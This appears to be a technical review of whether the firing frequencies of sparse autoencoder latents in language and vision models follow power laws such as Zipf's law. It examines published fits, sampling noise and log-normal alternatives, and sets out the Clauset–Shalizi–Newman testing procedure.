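# What power-law frequency distributions of learned features do and do not reveal about model concepts

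## Dictionary features, firing frequencies and Zipf's law

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable thing, such as French text or the name of a chemical element. Most directions are active on very little text, while a few are active on a great deal of it. When researchers plot how often each direction is active against its frequency rank, using logarithmic axes, much of the curve is close to a straight line. Several papers call this a power law and compare it with Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur. It is still unclear how the curve relates to the concepts inside the model.

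Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model used in much SAE research, the list has 768 numbers, so an activation is a point in 768-dimensional space. Researchers commonly assume that the model represents properties of the input as directions in this space, and that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the property is present.

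If all these directions had to be at right angles, 768 dimensions could represent only 768 properties, which seems far too few for a model of general text. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, they interfere with each other, so activity along one direction looks like faint activity along others.

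Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, in a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Superposition is therefore a reason to expect rare features and to give the dictionary more features than the activation has dimensions. It does not predict how rarity varies from one feature to the next, which the frequency curve describes.

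### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of non-negative numbers, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original. In the baseline version that Gao and colleagues describe, the two steps are

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_pre and b_enc are lists of offsets, and training adjusts all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and z gives the amount of each direction in the sum.

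Here, "latent" means a dictionary entry, whether or not it has a clear meaning. A concept is a property of the text that a person can define and count without an SAE, such as "this token is part of the name of a chemical element". Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume without evidence that latents correspond to concepts.

Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

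where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the numbers in z, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. The second term makes it expensive to use many latents at once. A latent fires on a token when its entry in z is above zero. Under the ReLU rule this happens whenever the number going into the ReLU (the pre-activation) is positive, however small it is.

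The penalty also shrinks all activations towards zero, including the useful ones. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries of z on each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error, usually with an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

TopK forces every token to use the same number of latents, whether the token is a rare technical term or a marker for the start of a document. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With their batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 largest activations in the batch, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Some tokens end up with one active latent and others with more than 80. Because a token's result now depends on the rest of its batch, they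 switch after training to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged across batches. A related design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

The activation rule affects what a firing count measures. Under TopK, a latent with a positive pre-activation does not fire if k other latents have larger pre-activations, so its count depends on the other latents as well as on the text.

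### Firing frequency and L0

The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it fires. Many papers call it feature density. It ignores how strongly the latent fires, so a barely positive activation counts as much as a large one. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token.

The firing frequencies of all latents sum to L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. In a grid with a row for each token, a column for each latent, and a mark wherever a latent fires, a latent's firing frequency is the number of marks in its column divided by the number of tokens. Summing these frequencies gives the total number of marks divided by the number of tokens, which is L0.

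Under TopK, the researcher fixes the sum of the latents' firing frequencies by choosing k before training. The average firing frequency is this sum, L0, divided by the number of latents, so a larger dictionary with the same k must have a lower average. *Llama Scope* (2024) uses a k of 50 at every width, and its histogram of firing frequencies moves towards the rare end as the dictionary grows, which would happen whatever the latents meant.

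Some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and 7% of their 16 million latents were dead by that standard. Zero has no logarithm, so latents with a frequency of zero do not appear on a logarithmic plot.

### Power laws, Zipf's law and the Zipf–Mandelbrot law

One quantity follows a power law in another when it is proportional to a fixed power of it. For ranked frequencies the law is

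f(r) ∝ r^(−s)

where f(r) is the frequency of the r-th most frequent item and s is the rank exponent. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope −s. Doubling the rank divides the frequency by 2^s at every point on the curve, so no rank is special.

Zipf's law is the case where the exponent s is near 1. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. If s were exactly 1 and "the" occurred as often as it does, "of" would occur 34,986 times and "and" 23,324 times. The fit is typically rough for the most common words. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* calls word frequencies "near-Zipfian", partly because the most common words are less frequent than the straight line predicts.

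Benoit Mandelbrot's generalisation allows for this with a shift q:

f(r) ∝ (r + q)^(−s)

This is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. The shift q flattens the curve at ranks below q but hardly matters at ranks far above it, where the curve is close to an ordinary power law. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted this form to SAE firing frequencies and found s ≈ 1.0 and q ≈ 6.8 for activations the size of GPT-2's. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports s between 1.0 and 1.2 in the middle of the curve. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, put the comparison with words to practical use by treating the latents of SAEs trained on search models as a vocabulary, with "approximately Zipfian collection statistics", and applying a classical keyword-ranking formula to it.

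### From the rank plot to the histogram

Papers show firing frequencies as either a rank plot or a histogram, and the same data can look quite different in each. The histogram shows the distribution of the frequencies themselves. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman defines a power law as a distribution in which the fraction of items whose value lies in a narrow interval around x is proportional to x^(−a). We call a the density exponent.

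To get from s to a, note that the rank of a latent with frequency x is the number of latents that fire at least that often. Write the Zipf–Mandelbrot law with its constant, x = C(r + q)^(−s), and solve for the rank:

r = (C/x)^(1/s) − q

The number of latents per unit of frequency is the rate at which r rises as x falls, which is the derivative with its sign reversed:

−dr/dx = (1/s) C^(1/s) x^(−(1 + 1/s))

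The exponent of the frequency density is therefore a = 1 + 1/s, where s is the exponent of the rank curve. Zipf's law (s = 1) gives a = 2, and a steeper rank curve with s = 1.2 gives a ≈ 1.83. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, derives a from s. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives s from a by integrating the density to get the rank, which gives s = 1/(a − 1).

Taking the derivative removes the shift q, which affects the density only by lowering the highest frequency, C/(1 + q)^s, at which the distribution stops. The density therefore stays straight but covers a shorter range, even when the head of the rank plot visibly bends. In Altmann's example, Australia's two largest cities have similar populations, which is a large departure from Zipf's law in the rank plot but barely noticeable in the frequency distribution. A rank plot can only go down because its items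 are sorted, as Altmann also points out, so a smooth decline is not evidence of a law.

The equivalence is algebraic and need not hold in real data. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of Zipf's law on more than 30,000 texts. One, a pure power law in the cumulative distribution of word frequencies, fit more than 40% of them.

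SAE papers usually plot the histogram over the logarithm of frequency, using bins of equal width on that scale. A bin around frequency x then spans a range proportional to x, so the number of latents in it is proportional to x · x^(−a), which equals x^(−1/s). With s = 1, each tenfold drop in frequency (from 1% to 0.1%, say) multiplies the count by ten. *Models of Universal Power-Law Distributions* states equivalently that the distribution becomes an exponential on a logarithmic scale, with a rate equal to the exponent of the cumulative distribution, here 1/s. The exponent read off such a plot depends on whether the counts have been divided by bin width. On log-log axes, raw counts give a slope of −1/s, while dividing each count by its bin's width in frequency, as Newman recommends, gives −a.

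The histogram of a pure power law therefore has no peak. Its bars keep growing down to the rarest latents and then stop. A bell-shaped histogram cannot follow a pure Zipf law over its whole range, because its bars shrink again at the rare end, which no positive value of s allows. Its right-hand side may still resemble a Zipf law over part of the range. The obvious candidate for a bell-shaped histogram is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. Its density is a parabola on log-log axes, and Newman remarks that a small enough piece of a parabola looks straight.

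### A dictionary of 24,576 latents

Take an SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 for each of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and an L0 of 32. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of this size and sparsity. Suppose that the firing frequencies follow a Zipf–Mandelbrot law exactly, with s = 1 and Ayonrinde's q = 6.8. The frequencies must sum to 32, which fixes the constant:

f(r) = 3.94 / (r + 6.8)

The most frequent latent fires on about half of all tokens, the 100th most frequent on about 3.7%, and the least frequent on about 0.016%, or one token in 6,200. About 420 latents, 1.7% of the dictionary, account for half of all firings.

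| Firing frequency | Number of latents | Share of dictionary | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 32 | 0.1% | 6.6 |
| 1% to 10% | 355 | 1.4% | 9.1 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3,546 | 14.4% | 9.1 |
| 0.016% to 0.1% | 20,643 | 84.0% | 7.2 |

The two middle rows, which are the only complete decades, show the tenfold growth. They add the same amount to L0, because one has ten times as many latents as the other but its latents fire a tenth as often.

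Without the shift (q = 0), the constant would be 2.99 and the top latent would have to fire on 299% of tokens, which is impossible. For a dictionary of this size, a pure Zipf law with s = 1 can hold only if L0 is below about 10.7. At an L0 of 32, arithmetic alone requires the head of the distribution to be flatter than that law, whatever the latents respond to.

The example also shows that a departure from the law affecting most of the dictionary can look like a slight droop at the end of a rank plot. On the plot's logarithmic rank axis, the first 387 latents take up 59% of the width, and the 20,643 rarest take up only the last 18%. In the histogram, those same rare latents make up 84% of the area.

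### Notation

The letters s, a and q keep the meanings above. A fourth, c, is needed for models in which an SAE can use several latents for a single feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features that vary in more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents that each represent a wide arc, or with many that each represent a narrow arc and leave a smaller error. If the loss on that feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−c), then c measures how quickly the loss falls as latents are added.

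Papers use α and β for nearly all of these quantities. The table translates between their notations, including that of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data whose features have known firing probabilities.

| Source | Symbols in the source | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Newman | α | a |
| Altmann | α, γ | s, a |
| *Dynamics on expanding spaces* | α, β | s, a |
| Ayonrinde | α, β | s, q |
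| *SynthSAEBench* | α | s |
| Michaud and colleagues | α, β | s − 1, c |

### Three accounts of the curve

On the concept-frequency account, latents track concepts, so the curve reflects the Zipf-like frequencies with which concepts occur in text. On the training account, the sparsity rule, the dictionary size and the course of optimisation shape the curve by determining how often each latent fires. On the generic account, the curve needs no more specific explanation, because many random processes that involve no concepts produce similar curves, as random typing does for words.

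All three can be partly true. Suppose a latent tracks a concept that is present on a share p of tokens. Let recall be the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, and precision the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. Both p × recall and f × precision measure how often the two coincide, so

f = p × recall / precision

If a concept is present on 1% of tokens and a latent detects it with 50% recall and 80% precision, the latent fires on 0.625% of tokens. Its firing frequency therefore depends on the concept's own frequency, p, and on training, through recall and precision. If recall and precision vary randomly from latent to latent, they act as random multipliers on the frequencies. Newman notes that the product of many random factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each factor.

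## What has been measured in trained dictionaries

Three papers report numerical fits of the curve. Ayonrinde used SAEs that Gao and colleagues had trained on GPT-2 and released openly. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard) used three of its own SAEs, trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) used an SAE trained on a vision model and counted images instead of tokens.

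| Source | Model and layer | Latents | Sample | s | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde | GPT-2 | over 20,000 | 100 million tokens | about 1.0 | 0.982 |
| Peter and Søgaard | Gemma-2-2B, layer 2 | 16,384 to 65,536 | 100,000 tokens | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
| Han and colleagues | SigLIP2, layer 26 | 18,432 | up to 76,000 images | 1.20 to 2.32 | 0.917 to 0.973 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for. A high R² is weak evidence for a power law, because many other decreasing curves also give a high R².

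### The language-model fits

Ayonrinde ran an SAE over about 100 million tokens, counted how often each latent fired, and fit the Zipf–Mandelbrot form to the pairs of rank and frequency. The R² is 0.982 over the whole curve and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. With s = 1 and q = 6.8, the fitted frequency falls by a factor of about 187 between those ranks, so the closer fit covers a little more than two orders of magnitude in frequency. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fire much less often than the curve predicts.

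Ayonrinde treats this shortfall as a fault of training rather than a failure of the law. A latent counts as "dying" if it is among the 25% least frequent and fires less than 60% as often as the fit predicts for its rank. An extra loss term is meant to bring such latents back into use. In one of the paper's SAE designs, the Zipf–Mandelbrot formula sets in advance how many tokens each latent fires on, so the resulting curve cannot be evidence for the law. An untrained SAE already follows a fitted curve over part of its range, departing from it at about rank 3,000, compared with about 24,000 after training.

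The later benchmark *SynthSAEBench* gives its planted features Zipf-distributed firing probabilities by default. It cites Ayonrinde's fit as part of its evidence that "concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws", but Ayonrinde counted how often latents fired, not how often concepts occurred.

Peter and Søgaard trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on 50 million tokens from the Pile. They counted how often each latent fired on 100,000 further tokens, then fitted a linear regression of log frequency on log rank, with no shift to adjust for the most frequent latents. The largest dictionary had a slightly shallower slope than the smaller ones. They describe the frequencies as an approximate power law in the central region, with a sharp decline in the tail, and propose a "Dictionary Power Law Hypothesis". They consider the pattern's recurrence at all three sizes strong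 evidence for the hypothesis.

The three dictionary sizes are a narrower test than they appear. Peter and Søgaard raised k in proportion to dictionary size, from 64 to 128 to 256, so the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens in every case. All three SAEs were also trained on the same early layer, layer 2, of the same model. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Geometry of Concepts* that many latents in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B correspond to a single token. If that holds at layer 2, the firing counts there may largely repeat token frequencies, which are already close to Zipf's law. A similar exponent in a middle layer would be stronger evidence about concepts.

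### Latents for images

SigLIP2, Google's image encoder, divides a picture into 729 patches and computes an activation for each. Han and colleagues trained their SAE on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 16 active latents per patch. For each image, they summed each latent's activations over all patches and kept the 16 latents with the largest totals. A latent's count is the number of images for which it is kept. About 3,133 latents are active in a typical image, so this selection discards more than 99% of them. The count therefore measures how often a latent is among the strongest in an image, and it could follow a power law even if the firing frequency did not.

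The cut also leaves most of the dictionary out of the fit. Across the seven datasets, between 527 and 3,240 latents appear at least once, which is 3% to 18% of the total. These counts show very uneven use of latents, which is a much weaker property than a power law. If each of the 5,994 reference images in the bird dataset drew its 16 latents at random, more than 99% of the dictionary would appear.

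Han and colleagues ran one SAE, with the same weights, on images of birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food, and obtained exponents s from 1.20 to 2.32. The exponent therefore depends on the data run through the dictionary, probably on both the mixture of subjects and the number of images.

All seven exponents are steeper than the value near 1 for words. Clavié and colleagues found the opposite for text when they plotted the latents of one of their SAEs (32,768 latents, k = 16) beside ordinary words over the same collection of web passages. The latents' curve starts with a group of terms that occur almost everywhere, then falls less steeply than the curve for words. Clavié and colleagues report no exponent and call the match to Zipf's law imperfect. Their plot also includes SPLADE, a search model trained to assign sparse weights to vocabulary words. SPLADE has no such group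 of very common terms, so a learned sparse code does not automatically develop one like that of language.

### Activation strength and the geometry of the dictionary

Papers also report power laws for two other properties of SAEs, and it is easy to read these as confirmation of the law for firing frequencies. The first is a latent's mean squared activation, which Gao and colleagues use as an approximate measure of how much the latent contributes to reconstruction. If z is the latent's activation and f its firing frequency, then

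E[z²] = f × E[z² | z > 0]

where the last factor is the average squared activation on the tokens where the latent fires. The two quantities have the same exponent if that factor does not vary with frequency. If it grows as a power f^b, with b positive, the exponent for mean squared activation is s(1 + b). If it varies irregularly, a power law in frequency need not carry over at all.

Peter and Søgaard found exponents of 1.03 to 1.27 for mean squared activation, close to their values for frequency, but R² was lower, at 0.741 to 0.857, and the tail again fell steeply. In Gao and colleagues' dictionaries, the logarithm of firing frequency is approximately normal, while the logarithm of mean squared activation looks more like a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. An exponential tail on a logarithmic scale is a power law on the original scale, so by their description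 activation strength has power-law tails and firing frequency does not.

The second property is how the dictionary's directions spread through activation space. Treated as points, the directions form a cloud, and the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix measure how widely it spreads along each principal axis. Li and colleagues found that these eigenvalues decay roughly as a power law in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, whereas random directions with no preferred orientation would give fairly even eigenvalues. They fitted a line to only the 100 largest eigenvalues because they attribute an abrupt drop among the smallest to limited data. The slopes were −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. The eigenvalues of the model's activations decay more slowly.

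Peter and Søgaard repeated the analysis on their layer-2 SAEs and found exponents of 0.54 to 0.72, with R² between 0.916 and 0.922. The fit is better than the one they obtained for firing frequencies, but it is not evidence about those frequencies. Each rank belongs to an axis of the cloud, so the number of ranks cannot exceed the dimension of the activation, however many latents the dictionary contains. The eigenvalues depend only on the decoder. Running the same SAE on legal contracts instead of web pages would change how often its latents fire but not the eigenvalues.

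### Flat head, straight middle, steep tail

When firing frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, the curves in these reports all start flatter than Zipf's law, run roughly straight through the middle ranks, and drop steeply among the rarest latents.

Gao and colleagues examined the most frequent latents in several SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The top three fire on about 40%, 35% and 30% of tokens, and all three respond to a token's position in the text. A pure Zipf law starting at 40% would put the second at 20% and the third at 13%. Adding Ayonrinde's shift of 6.8 to each rank gives 35% and 32%, close to the observed values. Ayonrinde gives a shift of 2.7 for English words, so the flattened head of the distribution extends further down the ranks in SAEs than in vocabulary.

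The head can also be much larger than this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE, trained on the open model Pythia, in which 10.18% of latents fire more than 90% of the time. Those latents alone bring L0 to more than 9% of the dictionary size, compared with 0.39% in Peter and Søgaard's SAEs. This SAE is the most extreme case evaluated in the paper, but it shows that training does not always produce a Zipf-like curve.

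The steep tail matters more for the choice of law because it can contain much of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues plotted a histogram of firing frequencies counted over 15 million tokens and described it as approximately log-normal, with a single peak. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had earlier found more than one peak in their histogram. Neither shape fits a pure power law. Ayonrinde's favourable fit and Gao and colleagues' bell-shaped histogram come from the same family of dictionaries, and they conflict partly because rank plots and histograms give different weight to rare latents.

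A log-normal distribution also produces all three parts of the rank curve. If the natural logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 2, so that one standard deviation is a factor of 7.4 in frequency, the slope of the rank curve is about −0.6 at 0.1% of the way down the ranking, −1.1 at 10%, −2.5 at the median and −10 at 90%. A reader who looked mainly at the first few thousand ranks of a large dictionary could mistake the gentle bend there for a straight line with a slope near −1.

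### Counting rare latents in 100,000 tokens

A steep tail can be partly due to sample size. In the earlier example of 24,576 latents, the rarest would fire about 16 times in a sample of 100,000 tokens. If firings are independent, that count typically varies by about 4, the square root of its expected value, so the estimated frequency is uncertain by about 25%.

Many latents fire so rarely that a sample can miss them. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that write text to activate a chosen latent, excludes latents that fire on less than 0.001% of tokens because they may be hard to interpret. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a latent at that limit is expected to fire once but has a 37% chance of never firing, in which case it drops out of a log-log regression. *Llama Scope* treats it as satisfactory if about 10% of latents never fire in a sample of this size.

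Sorting makes the problem worse. If 1,000 latents each fire on 0.003% of tokens, each is expected to fire three times in the sample. By chance, about 50 will not fire, about 150 will fire once, and a few will fire nine or ten times. When the researcher ranks them by count, they form a steep slope at the end of the plot, even though they all have the same true firing rate.

The counts are even noisier because tokens on the same subject occur together in text. Peter and Søgaard used passages of up to 512 tokens, and 100,000 tokens fill only about 195 such passages at full length. If a subject comes up in one passage in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 195 mentions it. A latent for that subject would probably record no firings, even if it fires dozens of times wherever the subject appears. Their training run was also short for rare latents. A latent that fires on 0.001% of tokens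 would have fired about 500 times in the 50 million training tokens.

Larger samples remove most of this noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measures the firing frequencies of its TopK SAEs over 100 million tokens, as Ayonrinde does. In a sample that size, a latent with a frequency of 0.001% fires about 1,000 times, and the counting error is roughly 3% if firings are independent. Ayonrinde's shortfall beyond rank 20,000 is therefore too large to be a counting error. In Peter and Søgaard's data, the steep tail may reflect both a real shortage of firings and the small sample, so the exponent and R² of a line fitted through those latents are also uncertain.

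## Whether the measured frequencies follow a power law

The exponents in the previous section come from fitting a curve to a rank plot, which gives an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a procedure for testing whether data follow one, and researchers in other fields usually start there. No SAE paper appears to have applied this procedure to firing frequencies.

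### Why a straight line proves little

Ranks come from sorting, so each point on a rank plot depends on all the points to its left. The usual formula for the standard error of a regression line assumes that the points are independent, and therefore gives an error that is far too small. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with a density exponent a of 2.5 and fitted a straight line to their rank plot. The fit gave 2.4869 with a standard error of 0.0003, which is close to the true value but more than 40 standard errors away. Lines fitted to two histograms of such data gave 1.39 and 1.19. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* reports a similar simulation in which straight-line methods also tended to give wrong exponents.

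R² is a poor test too. When frequencies span several orders of magnitude, their total variation is so large that a straight line can have a high R² even if the data follow a curve. Altmann lists fits of Zipf's law to ten books and the English Wikipedia. R² was above 0.97 for all eleven, yet formal tests rejected the law each time, with p-values below 0.0001. The estimated exponent also depended on the method. For *War and Peace* it was 1.44 by regression, and 1.84 and 1.20 by two versions of maximum likelihood.

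R² can be high even when frequencies don't follow a power law. If a dictionary's latent frequencies are exactly log-normal, a straight line fitted to the rank plot has an R² of 0.82, however wide the distribution is. (The logarithm of frequency is then normal, the negative logarithm of relative rank is exponential, and the correlation between them has a magnitude of 0.903.) In practice, latents that never fire drop out of the plot. If the rarest 5% to 10% are missing, R² rises to between 0.87 and 0.89, and standard deviations of log frequency from 1.2 to 1.5 give rank exponents of roughly 1.0 to 1.2.

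The R² values that Peter and Søgaard published for firing frequency lie in the same ranges, so they are not evidence against log-normal distributions, though they do not establish them either. If anything, they count against a single power law across the whole dictionary. Clauset and colleagues point out that a true power law rarely produces a low R² in a large sample, and a value below 0.9 is low for tens of thousands of latents.

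Regression also gives most of its weight to the latents with the least reliable frequencies. Each latent counts equally in the fit, and most of them are at the right-hand end of the logarithmic rank axis, so the fitted line mostly reflects that end rather than the whole plot.

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so restricting the fit to a straight-looking stretch does not solve the problem. Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Altmann mentions a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over at least two orders of magnitude. This rule excludes the weakest claims, but a wide log-normal also looks straight over two orders of magnitude.

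### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

The procedure works with the distribution of the frequencies themselves and not with the rank plot. Suppose that frequencies x at or above some cutoff x_min follow a power law:

p(x) = ((a − 1) / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−a)

The first step is to estimate a by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value under which the observed data would be most probable. If n latents have frequencies x₁, …, xₙ above the cutoff, the logarithm of that probability is

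n ln(a − 1) − n ln x_min − a Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives the estimate

â = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

with a standard error of about (â − 1)/√n. The formula is simpler for the rank exponent. Since s = 1/(a − 1), the estimate of s is the average of ln(xᵢ / x_min), or how far the latents lie above the cutoff, on average, on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000 latents above the cutoff and s near 1, the standard error of s is about 0.03.

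Firing counts are whole numbers, but the formula above is for continuous data. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to whole-number data that started at 1, they got an exponent of 4.46 instead of the true 2.5. Replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in the formula reduces the error to about 1% when x_min is at least 6.

The second step is to choose the cutoff. If it is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow the law, which biases the exponent. If it is too high, the fit throws away good data. For each candidate cutoff, the researcher fits a and then calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

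D = max |S(x) − P(x)|

where S(x) is the cumulative distribution of the data above the cutoff and P(x) is that of the fitted law. D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The researcher keeps the cutoff with the smallest D. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the true cutoff.

The third step tests whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The researcher generates many artificial datasets of the same size as the real one. Each value comes from the fitted power law with probability n/N, where N is the total number of observations, and otherwise from the real data below the cutoff. The researcher then fits a power law to each artificial dataset, estimating a new cutoff each time, and records its D. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger D than the real one. Clauset and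 colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial datasets are enough to estimate p to within 0.01.

A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with a power law. They may be equally compatible with something else, and with few observations they usually are. The last step is therefore to compare the power law with specific rivals, such as the log-normal and the exponential. The researcher fits the rival to the same data above the same cutoff and calculates the log-likelihood ratio

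LR = Σ [ln p_power(xᵢ) − ln p_rival(xᵢ)]

A positive LR favours the power law and a negative LR favours the rival, but the sign of a value near zero could be due to chance. LR is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately normal, and the spread of those terms shows how far LR could fall from zero by chance if the two distributions fitted equally well. This gives a second p-value, and here a small value means the sign of LR is reliable.

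A power law with an exponential cutoff, x^(−a) e^(−λx), includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0. It therefore always fits at least as well, and any comparison of the two has to allow for this.

### Results for words and other quantities

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had described as following power laws. They rejected the power law for seven and could not reject it for the other 17. The table gives five of the results, with LR in units of its expected chance variation.

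| Quantity | Observations | Above cutoff | a | p for power law | LR against log-normal (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2,958 | 1.95 | 0.49 | 0.40 (0.69) |
| Populations of US cities | 19,447 | 580 | 2.37 | 0.76 | −0.09 (0.93) |
| Telephone calls received | 51,360,423 | 102,592 | 2.09 | 0.63 | −2.03 (0.04) |
| Sizes of web downloads | 226,386 | 6,794 | 2.48 | 0.00 | 1.77 (0.08) |
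| Visits to websites | 119,724 | 50,981 | 1.81 | 0.00 | −10.21 (0.00) |

Both tests are needed to judge whether data follow a power law. The telephone data pass the first test, but a log-normal fits them significantly better than a power law does. The web downloads fail the first test, and a log-normal fits them even worse than a power law does, so neither distribution describes them well.

Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law as "good" for only one dataset, word frequencies. The density exponent of 1.95 corresponds to a rank exponent of 1.05, close to Zipf's law. But the fit covers only words that appear at least 7 times, which are 16% of the different words in the novel, and the comparison with the log-normal was inconclusive. They could rule out the log-normal for only one of the 24 datasets, the web downloads.

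The cutoff probably explains why Altmann lists *Moby Dick* among the books that fail the test. Rare words make up most of a vocabulary, and their frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law predicts. Altmann also compared several formulas for the rank curve on nine collections of text, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 222 billion words of English books. In all nine, the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, which Ayonrinde fitted to latents, did worse than a "double power law" with the same number of adjustable parameters. The double power law has a slope of −1 up to some rank and a steeper slope after it. For Spanish books, the slope changes to −1.77 at about rank 8,200.

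Ayonrinde attributes the shortage of firings at the rare end of the SAE curve to a fault in training. But words show a similar shortage in large collections of text, where training can't be the cause, so the SAE shortage may have another explanation.

### Log-normal firing frequencies

The log-normal is the most important rival for latents, because Gao and colleagues described their histogram of firing frequencies as approximately log-normal. To see what its rank plot looks like, write a latent's frequency as x = exp(μ + σz), where z is a standard normal variable and σ is the log-standard deviation. The share of latents that fire at least this often is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rank is proportional to this share. The slope of the rank plot on logarithmic axes is then

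d ln x / d ln r = −σ (1 − Φ(z)) / φ(z)

where φ is the normal density. The fraction on the right grows steadily from the most frequent latents to the rarest, so the curve starts shallow and keeps getting steeper.

The next table compares a log-normal with σ = 1.5 to the Zipf–Mandelbrot example from the first section (s = 1, q = 6.8). Both dictionaries have 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32.

| Position in ranking | Rank | Log-normal frequency | Slope | Zipf–Mandelbrot frequency | Slope |
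|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.4% | 99 | 2.3% | −0.5 | 3.7% | −0.9 |
| Top 10% | 2,458 | 0.29% | −0.85 | 0.16% | −1.0 |
| Median | 12,288 | 0.042% | −1.9 | 0.032% | −1.0 |
| Top 90% | 22,118 | 0.006% | −7.7 | 0.018% | −1.0 |

At the first three ranks in the table, the two frequencies differ by less than a factor of two, which is a small gap on a plot covering several orders of magnitude. The log-normal also needs no shift q to flatten its head and no separate explanation for the rare latents. The two distributions differ most in those rare latents. In the log-normal dictionary, 26% of latents fire less often than the rarest latent in the Zipf–Mandelbrot one.

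A wider log-normal is harder to tell from a power law. On logarithmic axes, the slope of its density changes by 2.3/σ² for every factor of ten in frequency. The change is about 1.0 when σ is 1.5, which is easy to see, but only about 0.26 when σ is 3.

However, one published result is hard to reconcile with a log-normal. Ayonrinde's fitted curve has a slope close to −1 from rank 100 to rank 20,000, with an R² of 0.996. A log-normal curve would become several times steeper over those ranks, unless the dictionary is many times larger than 20,000 latents. Changing a log-normal's width multiplies all its slopes by the same factor, so the slope at the median is always 3.7 times the slope at the top 0.4%. The result is strong evidence against a log-normal if the R² was computed on the logarithms of frequency, but weak evidence if it was computed on the frequencies themselves, because the few hundred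 most frequent latents would then largely determine it.

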